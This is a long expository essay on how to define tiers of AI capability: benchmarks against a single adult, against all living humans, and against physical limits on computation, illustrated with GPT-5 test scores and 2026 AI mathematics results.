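Hendrycks and colleagues built a test based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing more than a century of results from mental tests. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow abilities such as induction at the bottom. Most of the major tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow it. The researchers adapted the theory's broad abilities into ten components, each worth up to 10 points, and they define AGI as a total score of 100.

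They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
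| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Choose the flat shape that can't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal; copy a text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

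The test is a set of task descriptions, which anyone can apply by hand using the best evaluations available at the time. That makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two graders may give the same model different scores.

The "well-educated adult" is also a higher standard than the name suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered all the tested areas, and that a college degree isn't enough. Many graduates would presumably score below 100%.

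The test leaves out the skills that people learn for a particular job. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from an earlier statement of the theory, including smell, touch, bodily movement and domain-specific knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude the physical abilities because they want to measure only the mind, and they also exclude specialised, economically valuable know-how. A system could therefore score 100 without knowing how a law office files a lease. It would have the general abilities of a well-educated adult but might still need training to match any particular paralegal.

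There seem to be no published scores for newer models. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, uses their original table. The 57% therefore describes a 2025 model, and better systems have appeared since. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, wrote that we were "already halfway to AGI" and that ordinary research and engineering would achieve most of the remaining progress. Khoja, who also worked on the test, gave a 50% chance that some system would score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. He later said that new models had made him more confident. But the remaining points could take more time and effort than the first half did, especially since GPT-5 had made no progress on one of the ten abilities.

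### Disputes about the score

The equal weights have attracted the most criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that they treat a complete failure of memory as no worse than a complete failure of speed. A slow system can still think, but Reynolds doubts that we should call a system generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the test for specifying whom it compares AI with, but argues that the researchers should say that they chose the weights themselves, since the psychological theory didn't determine them.

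They acknowledge this and describe other weightings as reasonable. The choice of abilities also affects the result. The older list of 16 treats storage and retrieval as one ability, while the AGI test counts them separately, so long-term memory is worth 20 points. If we merged the two and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would score 61%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging itself, because it lets a strength make up for a missing ability. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages. For abilities s₁ to sₙ, the score is

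Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. p = 0 gives the geometric mean (by a separate formula), p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, and as p goes to minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. The 58% is one point above the figure in the current version of the AGI paper.

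The direction of this correction makes sense, but the exact numbers mean little. GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, so its geometric mean should also be zero. Fourati reports 16% because he replaces every zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formulas working. If that number were a thousand times smaller, the 16% would fall to 8%. He also considers a hypothetical model that scores 30% on memory storage but is otherwise identical to GPT-5. Its ordinary average is three points higher than GPT-5's, while its geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. Fourati notes that his totals are close to the two models' scores on some hard reasoning tests, but those tests use unrelated scales, so the resemblance is weak evidence.

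None of these averages can determine a system's tier, because no strength makes up for something that the person can do and the system can't. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to this view when they warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

A deeper disagreement is about workarounds for poor memory. Developers can give a model a very long text to read before each answer, or let it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions" and say they create a brittle illusion of generality. Under the ladder of tiers, as under Morris and colleagues' levels, a result counts whatever the method. If a model with a notebook reliably recalls last week's conversation within the budget, that recall is in the range of the model and notebook together. Hendrycks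 and colleagues expect the long-text method to break down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If it does, the model will fail those tasks, so the ladder needs no special rule against workarounds.

### Uneven profiles

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, including calculus, but none for three things many children can do: hearing whether two nonsense words rhyme, repeating a rhythm, and remembering what they were told the day before.

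GPT-5 and a child can each do tasks that the other can't, so neither one's range includes the other's. The tiers compare ranges by whether one contains the other, so ranges can't always be put in order the way heights can. A system like GPT-5 is therefore neither above nor below human level. It hasn't reached the tier, but it would be misleading to place it below a person whom it beats at most of the tasks on the list.

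Combining strong programs doesn't solve the problem. Yampolskiy suggested in 2020 that an agent with all the abilities of existing AI systems would, on average, outperform any individual across all possible problems. Even if he was right, an agent with a high average would still fall short of the first tier if it couldn't tie a shoelace or comfort a friend.

How much a gap matters depends on the person being matched. A system that can't process images might match a blind lawyer but not a sighted one. A person with severe amnesia may still reason and talk well, and most of us would say that she has general intelligence, although she couldn't hold most jobs. Her case counts against Reynolds's inclination to treat memory as essential to general intelligence. But a system meant to match an ordinary paralegal still needs memory, because a paralegal has to remember her clients.

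Developers may close some gaps quickly. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning in 2023, and GPT-5 scored seven out of ten. Researchers also search for gaps. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how staff looked for failures by two 2026 models in games that test planning and adaptation to unfamiliar situations. The staff wrote out a strategy for each game and used AI tools to compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. A list of failures like this helps a forecaster more than an overall score because it shows which gaps remain.

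By the time an AI system reaches human level at its weakest ability, it will probably be far better than a human at most other things. If its mathematics reached human level years before its memory did and kept improving, it would already do mathematics that very few adults can follow by the time its memory caught up. So there may never be a system roughly equal to a human at everything.

### Human level at what price?

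AI Impacts uses two standards: human level at any cost and human level at human cost. A system may reach them months or decades apart, depending on how fast prices fall. If a system costs a thousand times as much as the person it matches and its price falls by nine tenths every year, it will cost the same as the person after three years. If the price only halves each year, it will take about ten years.

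An AI system with uneven abilities also has uneven costs across tasks. Suppose a paralegal costs $40 an hour and spends 38 hours of her week on summaries and two on arranging hearings by phone. A system does an hour's worth of summaries for $1 but needs $400 to do an hour's worth of phone calls. It fails the test of human cost on phone calls, where it costs ten times as much as she does. Yet it costs $838 for the whole week, and she costs $1,600. Her employer might replace her with the system even though it hasn't reached human level at human cost on every task.

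The price of human labor varies too. The same system might be cheaper than a paralegal in New York but more expensive than one in Manila who does identical work. A forecast that uses human cost therefore has to specify a wage as well as a person. The Forecasting Research Institute allows the system to cost up to five times as much as the human, which brings the predicted date forward, but by less than a year if the system's price falls by 90% annually.

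## Matching all living humans

A law firm can compare an AI system with one paralegal. Developing a vaccine takes thousands of people, so a system that might do it needs to be compared with a larger group. There are at least three ways to combine the abilities of the people in that group.

### Union, parallel and collective readings

Under the *union reading*, humanity can do a task if at least one living person can do it alone. The *parallel reading* adds tasks that people can split into parts and do separately, after which someone only has to gather the results. Under the *collective reading*, people may also talk to each other, which lets them do tasks where each person's part depends on everyone else's.

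Suppose the only living humans are Ana, a bilingual paralegal; Ben, a structural engineer; and Chloe, a nurse. They have one day for each task.

| Task | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Union | Parallel | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange a meeting by phone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise a lease in Spanish | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Work out the load on a beam | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
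| Dress a burn | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Index 300 letters | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plan a clinic in a leased shop | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Ana, Ben and Chloe can each index 100 letters in a day, so together they can index 300 without talking to each other. But they have to keep checking with each other when they plan the clinic, because if Ben moves a wall, he may breach a lease that only Ana understands or block a route that Chloe needs for stretchers.

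A system can outperform every person on average and still fall short of what all people can do between them. Suppose three people each score 10 out of 10 in their own field and 2 in the other two, for an average of 4.7. A system that scores 6 in all three fields has a higher average than any of them, but in each field one of them does better work. People who claim that an AI "beats any human" across many fields often don't say whether it beats each person's average or the best person in each field.

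The parallel reading also counts problems that someone solves by luck. Suppose 5,000 mathematicians each have an independent 0.1% chance of solving a problem within a year, and each can recognise a correct proof. No single mathematician can solve it at any sensible reliability threshold, so the problem is outside the union. But the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Research works partly like this, so the union reading is a poor guide to what a scientific field can achieve.

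### Copies in place of a team

The three readings may differ less for software than for people. Developers can copy a program, so a system that covers the union can also do the parallel tasks if the developers have the hardware and budget to run enough copies.

Copies of a system might even reproduce teamwork. Ben's part in planning the clinic is a series of small tasks, such as reading Ana's latest message, changing the drawing and replying. If a system can do all of Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's tasks as well as each of them can, then three copies messaging each other can plan the clinic.

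This argument works only if the reliability threshold is high. If a project takes 1,000 steps and a system gets each one right 99.9% of the time, the chance of completing it without a mistake is 37%. At 50% reliability, the system would get even ten steps right only about once in a thousand tries. Human teams make mistakes too, but they catch many of them, so the copies have to be as good as people at finding errors. Copies of one program may also share blind spots, while Ben and Chloe are likely to notice different things.

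Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for this kind of system. He distinguishes a *speed* superintelligence, which is like a human mind but faster, from a *quality* superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A *collective* superintelligence achieves superior performance by combining many smaller intelligences, so a million copies of a system no smarter than Ben could qualify if they coordinated well enough.

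### Adding time: t-AGI

*t-AGI*, a framework from 2023, replaces the single threshold for AGI with a scale based on time. A system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t for the task. The demands grow with t:

| Time t | Examples of what the system must do better than most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognise an object; judge whether a sentence is grammatical |
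| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text or video; look up a fact |
| 1 hour | Sit an exam; diagnose a patient; learn the rules of a new game |
| 1 day | Review a scientific paper; develop an app; negotiate a deal |
| 1 month | Supervise a large project; write an operating system; make a scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Almost everything |

The time limit applies only to the humans. The framework mostly leaves out how much computation the AI uses, on the assumption that a system able to do a task will rarely need much of the world's computing power. It uses experts because most people have too little experience with most tasks for the comparison to be meaningful. METR's time horizon applies a similar idea to software tasks.

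The scale stops at about a year because longer projects can almost always be split into shorter ones. This argument is less convincing for research. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's last theorem for about seven years. A reader can now divide his proof into parts, but much of his work was finding out which parts it needed.

A second number extends the scale to groups. A (t,n)-AGI outperforms any group of n humans who work together for time t. A (1 hour, 1)-AGI outperforms any single person given an hour. A (1 month, 100)-AGI outperforms any 100 people working together for a month, which is something like a company with an urgent project. The framework's suggested threshold for superintelligence is (1 year, 8 billion), which means outperforming all living humans working together for a year.

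The number of people and the time they are given aren't interchangeable. One person working for a year and 365 people working for a day both do 365 days of labour, but only the one person can build on earlier days' results. The top bar, matching all eight billion people, is also impossible to test because nobody can get them all to collaborate. How well they would do depends on who organises them. Without good management, most of the eight billion would add nothing to a project in string theory, and answering their questions could slow down the few hundred who understood it.

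A more serious objection is that the clock doesn't count what the humans learned before it started. The physicist Edward Witten can answer many questions about string theory in a second, using intuitions that took decades to build. Some people would therefore let the human start with only the knowledge that appears many times on the internet. Others would drop the clock and measure how long it would take to train someone for the task. One version of this measure, meant for people, is the number of months a smart recent graduate would need. For language models, the trainee would be someone who had read the whole internet.

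For example, an engineer who has spent a month or two working on a new type of lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can immediately list the consequences of using a weaker laser. A defender of t-AGI would say that the real task is to spend a month developing the lidar, so it belongs at t = 1 month, and that it is unfair to test a machine on one engineer's unpublished work. The critic can reply by asking the expert to pose a question that no AI can answer, and then answer it. Choosing a promising area and exploring it is also a human ability, and no list of short questions will measure it.

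This is the earlier problem of whether a budget includes preparation, on a much larger scale. Eight billion people with an average age of over 30 bring more than 240 billion years of experience to their one year of work.

### Legg's minimal and full AGI

Shane Legg, now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, uses a scale that runs from minimal AGI through full AGI to ASI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Minimal AGI keeps his original meaning of AGI, while full AGI is close to the union reading, because no single person can do everything it covers.

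In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, an interview Google DeepMind published on 11 December 2025, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. Those years depend on minimal AGI arriving in 2028, so they are not his 50% dates for full AGI.

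To pass his test, a system must first complete a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system must then search for months without finding a weak point. This would be a good way to find failures at ordinary tasks, such as errands and phone calls, that average scores hide. The test would be much harder to run for full AGI, because a few dozen testers can't tell whether a system matches the best living translator of Akkadian, the best violin maker's understanding of varnish and every other rare skill. They would need help from a large share of the world's specialists.

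### Comparing systems with organisations

The physicist Anthony Aguirre defines "full" AGI as AI that performs at the level of top human experts on essentially all cognitive tasks and can learn new skills. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he notes that no human has this intelligence, but that a large group of top experts would have it if combined. He asks readers to imagine the ten most capable people they know of merged into one person who speaks 100 languages, never tires and works for less than the minimum wage.

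One mind with the skills of ten experts can do more than the tasks each expert could do alone. For example, a lawyer who is also an engineer and a nurse can plan a clinic without consulting other experts. But one mind can do only so much work in a given time, so Aguirre's full AGI might plan a clinic alone and still be unable to index a national archive within a few days. Aguirre uses "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms collective human expertise, whether in generality, quality, speed or some other respect. As a minimum, he suggests many AGIs that are each much better than the best human expert, run at 100 times human speed and coordinate extremely well.

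Some AI researchers define ASI more exactly as a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They compare the system with the best that a well-coordinated group drawn from the whole human population could achieve, whether through its best member or a team of ideal size. This definition resembles the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale, but uses organisations instead of individuals as the comparison. The ASI may itself consist of millions of copies.

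To make this concrete, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI must reliably do better in at most a tenth of the time, or about a year. A group of 30,000 experts would put in 300,000 years of work. In the one year that t-AGI's top bar allows, everyone alive would put in eight billion years of work, over 25,000 times as much. But the smaller group contains only experts, and ten years is long enough to try an idea, see it fail and build on what they learned, so each group could probably do things that the other couldn't.

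OpenAI reportedly has an internal scale for progress towards "human-level AI" with five levels: conversation, reasoning, agents, innovation and organisations. A system at the top level can do the work of an organisation. Critics object that the upper levels describe superintelligence rather than human-level AI. A system that reasons as well as someone with a doctorate, but much faster and in every subject, exceeds any one person's abilities. A system that does the work of an organisation may fit Bostrom's description of a collective superintelligence.

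They also doubt that the levels come in this order. Many people can act on their own for days without being able to reason at doctoral level, and many organisations that run grocery stores or taxis employ nobody with a doctorate. A system could therefore do the work of some organisations before it could invent anything. "The work of an organisation" is also as vague as "human level" is for individuals, because it covers both a corner shop and a space agency.

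### Who counts as living

The word "living" excludes dead people but not the work they left behind. For example, any physicist can use Newton's mechanics, but it is hard to say whether anyone alive could invent it from nothing, because everyone able to try has already learned it.

Some human abilities disappear. If the last speaker of a language without a dictionary dies, nobody alive can translate a recording of it. Under the union reading, a system that could do everything else living humans can do would then reach the tier without having changed. Births and education raise the standard again. When someone learns a new surgical technique, a system must match that ability too.

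AI is the hardest tool to deal with. If people may use any tool, including the system under test, they can do everything it can, so it can never surpass them. They could even match an artificial superintelligence by first building one. Limiting the imaginary experts to the technology of 2010 prevents this, but it also makes them weaker than today's experts in fields where the tools have since improved, whether or not AI improved them.

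Another way to make the comparison is to give a large group of people the system and see whether they can do more with it than it does alone. If they can't, people have become obsolete at those tasks. This is usually a higher bar than beating people who have no AI, since people can do more with a strong AI. The test could mislead, because people who add nothing to a system's reasoning might still decide which results are worth having.

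A claim that an AI system matches all living humans should specify one date for the people being compared and another for their tools. Otherwise, AI's own work may raise the standard. For example, mathematicians can learn a method from a machine's proof and use it on the next problem, and a later system then has to match them.

### New mathematics in 2026

Mathematics offers some of the clearest evidence about this tier because researchers keep lists of problems nobody has solved, but the lists have to be accurate. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found old papers containing the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, marks a problem as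 open if he doesn't know of a solution.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has since built a more careful test with Bloom's help. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in the proof language Lean, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

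Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts, often with bigger budgets. Astra solved five problems at least once, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problems 74 and 126 look safely within Astra's range at a budget of $300. Problem 1 needs a larger budget and is borderline at a 50% threshold. Three attempts are too few to tell whether the last two problems are within range. Another 172 attempts, on most of the remaining problems, all failed, but some may have failed because Astra couldn't translate a proof into Lean. An OpenAI model had earlier disproved another Erdős conjecture, about distances between points, in 18 pages. Writing that argument in Lean took 1.2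 million lines, mainly because it used a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, a quarter of the list, in about two months, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release on 6 October, which contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. An unreleased model wrote the manuscripts after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive public service.

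The claims include a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 1/2. The manuscript claims to show that it has none with real part greater than 7/8. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal".

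It is still uncertain how much of this is correct. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). At release, only 127 of the 372 problems came with Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share of main results with Lean proofs at about 42%. The two figures may be based on different definitions of a single result. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

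A Lean proof rules out almost every logical error. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, and to judge whether the result matters. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts close to his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

Readers also can't calculate a reliable success rate from the release. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9%, but some results are only partial solutions, and OpenAI published the ones it considered significant. It hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve, so nobody outside the company can check whether mathematicians could solve some of them.

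A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The proof shows that a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, and it answers one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but hard to learn from. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, has said only that the problem is "apparently" solved, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

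International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* describes about 10,000 AI agents exchanging 2.7 million messages over 88 hours. How many people they were equivalent to depends on whether we count hours or text. Their hours add up to about 440 working years, roughly what a large mathematics department works in a few years. They also produced roughly 130 billion tokens (pieces of words), or perhaps 100 billion words. Someone writing 1,000 words every working day would need about 400,000 years to write that much, so by this measure the agents resembled a whole research field.

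### "Had not" and "could not"

If these results hold up, no human had produced them, but what matters for this tier is whether living humans could have.

There is good evidence that living humans could have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone agreed it would be the next Millennium Problem to be solved. Two researchers, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had already solved a related problem about fluids. They allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If they are right, part of the output was already the work of humans.

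Many of the other problems had gone unsolved for decades, but that is weaker evidence than it looks that people couldn't solve them. Suppose mathematicians have spent 100 person-years on a problem without solving it, and each person-year had the same independent chance of success. If that chance was 1%, they would still have failed 37% of the time. Another 1,000 person-years, which a field of 1,000 people could complete in one calendar year, would then almost certainly succeed. It would take about 300 person-years of failed work to be 95% confident that the chance is below 1%, and a chance slightly below 1% would still be enough for a large field to solve the problem. Real attempts are not independent, since people trained in the same way try the same methods. This makes repeated failure more likely, but it also means a new idea could make the problem much easier.

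The case that humans could not have done it is much stronger for short time limits. No mathematician can reliably settle a problem of this kind in three hours, and it is hard to believe that all of them together could have written the whole October collection in the few weeks the model took. The model may already produce mathematics that living humans can't produce in three weeks, but nobody knows whether they could produce it in 30 years. A forecast that AI will do mathematics "beyond humans" needs to say how much time the humans get, because with a short limit it may already have come true.

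A person could have written a proof even if it is unreadable. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI himself, told NPR that the Navier–Stokes paper "is not written for humans". People might still have found the same argument and written it up better. Readability matters when people want to learn from a proof, but it counts toward matching people's output only if the task's rule requires it.

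Length alone can show that an output is beyond people working by hand. If everyone alive wrote one symbol a second for a year without sleeping, they would write about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ symbols, so they could not write a longer text in that year. The 2026 proofs are all far shorter than this. The difficulty with a proof of a few hundred pages is finding it, and nobody has shown that the search would have taken people too long.

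## Matching any intelligence in this universe

Nobody knows whether intelligence exists beyond Earth. The height of the third tier therefore depends on whether "any intelligence in this universe" means every intelligence that exists or every one that the laws of physics allow.

If only existing intelligences count, nobody knows how high this tier is. If nothing elsewhere in the universe rivals human intelligence, the tier adds little to that of all living humans except a few things that animals do better, such as bats finding moths in the dark by echo. An older civilisation in another galaxy could make the tier far higher, until that civilisation died out. We might never learn that it had existed or died out, because light from distant enough galaxies will never reach us.

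The second meaning is more useful because the laws of physics don't depend on which intelligences exist, and physicists can use those laws to calculate limits for every system made of matter and energy. In an infinite universe the two meanings might agree, since everything that physics allows might exist somewhere.

"Every possible intelligence" still needs a restriction. Suppose the task is to find the secret 512-bit key to a cipher. For every 512-bit number, a machine that only prints that number is physically possible, so one of these machines prints the right key. If they all count, the tier contains every task with a short answer, even if no one could ever work the answer out. Block's lookup table raised the same problem, and the solution is again to include the work of preparing a machine in its budget. It also helps to choose the key after the machine is finished.

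The published idea closest to this tier comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who in 2019 ranked systems by how well they handle situations nobody prepared them for. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes his scale. It goes from surprises within one task, to surprises across a group of related tasks, to everything within human experience, which Chollet calls "generality". He says one could in theory add "universality", which would cover "any task that could be practically tackled within our universe". That definition leaves out many of the arbitrary problems in the No Free Lunch theorem, a result about every possible problem, but it doesn't specify how much time, matter or energy is practical.

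### How much computing physics allows

In the 1960s, the mathematician and biophysicist Hans Bremermann calculated a limit on how fast any piece of matter can process information. A mass m contains energy mc², and quantum mechanics limits how fast a system with a given energy can change from one distinguishable state to another. Bremermann's limit is mc²/h bits per second, where h is Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram. The calculation assumes that all of the mass's energy goes into computing, so a real computer at the limit would resemble an explosion.

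A computer with the mass of the Earth could process about 8 × 10⁷⁴ bits per second. If testing a cipher key took only as much work as reading it, the computer could try every 256-bit key in about ten hours. Trying every 512-bit key would take about 10⁷⁴ years.

The physicist Seth Lloyd made the best-known estimate for the whole observable universe in 2002. His paper *Computational capacity of the universe* starts from a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is h/2π. For one kilogram, this gives about four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each one runs more slowly.

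To get the total for the universe, Lloyd multiplies the density of matter ρ by c² and by a volume of (ct)³, where t is the universe's age. This gives the available energy. Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the number since the Big Bang:

N ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ

N is about 10¹²⁰ for a density of 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and an age of about 10¹⁰ years. He calculates a memory of about 10⁹⁰ bits by imagining all matter converted into radiation, the state with the most possible arrangements. By comparison, he estimates that all the computers people had ever built had performed no more than about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

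These are upper limits, and nobody knows how to get near them. Lloyd ignores factors of about ten, and his figures apply only to the region whose light has had time to reach us. If the gravitational field can also store information, the limit on memory rises to about 10¹²⁰ bits, but this figure is provisional because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity. The very early universe hardly changes the totals. Lloyd estimates that inflation, the period of extremely fast expansion at the start, contributed between 10⁸ and 10³² operations.

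Lloyd's total also covers only the past. *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* points out that the universe's information capacity grows as it ages and light arrives from farther away. But the universe's expansion is accelerating, which puts a growing share of its matter permanently out of reach. *Universal Limits on Computation* calculates that any computer can therefore do only a finite amount of future processing, comparable to Lloyd's figure for the past, so the third tier will stay limited however much time passes.

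The limit on memory rules out some outputs. No intelligence in this universe can write down a text of 10²⁰⁰ random bits, because there isn't enough room to store it. The limit on operations is harder to apply, because it rules out particular methods, and a faster method may exist for the same task. Trying all the 512-bit keys one at a time takes about 10¹⁵⁴ steps, far over Lloyd's limit. A quantum computer using a search method that Lov Grover discovered in 1996 would need about 10⁷⁷ steps, or more if many computers shared the work, which is within the limit. Showing that the limit on operations puts a task beyond every intelligence in this universe requires a proof that no method is fast enough, and mathematicians have found such proofs for very few tasks of practical interest.

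Perfect chess, the example of a third-tier output given at the start, looks feasible by these numbers. Chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. Recording whether each one is a win, a loss or a draw takes two bits, so a table of all of them would need about 10⁴⁵ bits. At one bit per atom of silicon, the table would weigh less than a thousandth as much as the Moon.

### Tasks with a ceiling

At some tasks, extra computing makes no difference because people already do as well as possible. A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, and no intelligence in this universe or any other can do better than draw against an opponent who makes no mistakes. All four tiers are therefore equal at this task.

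Play is *optimal* when no possible player could improve on it. This is different from superhuman play, which only has to be better than any human's. A chess program can be superhuman and still not be optimal, while an adult can play noughts and crosses optimally.

| Task | Best possible result | Who achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Guess whether a radioactive atom will decay within its half-life | Right half the time | Anyone with a coin |
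| Play noughts and crosses | Never lose | A careful adult |
| Multiply two ten-digit numbers | The exact product | A careful adult with paper, or a calculator |
| Play draughts | Never lose | A computer program, since 2007 |
| Play chess | Probably never lose, but nobody has proved it | Nobody, as far as anyone knows |

The best possible performance on a task depends on how the task is scored. If noughts and crosses against a six-year-old is scored by wins, an adult who only avoids losing will draw some games that a better judge of children could win by setting the right traps. If the multiplication is scored by speed, the calculator beats the adult, and a computer close to Bremermann's limit would be enormously faster than the calculator.

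Ceilings also provide the clearest evidence that a system has reached this tier at a particular task. Testers can't compare a system with every possible intelligence, but a mathematical proof can show that none would beat it. A team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer solved draughts this way. Without a proof, testers can discover that a system falls short when somebody produces something better, but they can't confirm that it has reached the tier.

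People can badly misjudge how far they are from the best possible performance. Before 2016, some professional Go players thought they were one or two stones weaker than a perfect player. A stone is one extra move at the start of the game. After playing against AlphaGo, they thought the gap was three or four stones.

### The argument from pencil and paper

Some people think that humans reached this tier long ago at every task, including those they currently do badly. Chollet considers what would follow for AI research. If human intelligence were universal, copying the brain might be the shortest way to finish the field's work. If it is a collection of abilities suited to human problems, the work has no natural end. He favours the latter view, but there is a simple argument against him:

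1. Everything in this universe, including the workings of any intelligence, follows laws that a computer program can simulate as accurately as anyone wants.
2. So if an intelligence can produce an output, some program can produce it too.
3. A person with pencil and paper can carry out each step of any program.
4. With enough paper and time, that person can carry out all the steps.
5. So a person can produce any output that any intelligence in this universe can.

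The first premise is plausible but unproven. Lloyd reports that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any system whose parts interact only with their neighbours. A person can simulate the quantum computer on paper, though as far as anyone knows this can take exponentially more steps. Whether gravity can also be simulated this way depends on a quantum theory of gravity, which we don't yet have. Random events are less of a problem, since the person can throw dice.

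The third premise is the safest. Alan Turing designed his idealised machine in 1936 by analysing what a human clerk does when calculating. People make mistakes, but they can repeat each step until they are confident it is right.

The first problem is the assumption of "enough paper and time". At one step per second without sleep, a person would complete about 2.5 billion steps in 80 years, and all eight billion people together would complete about 2 × 10¹⁹. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second does that many in under six hours. Llama-3-8B, the small language model that needed many attempts at its mathematics questions, performs about 16 billion additions and multiplications for each piece of a word, so working out one piece by hand would take about 500 years, even at one operation per second.

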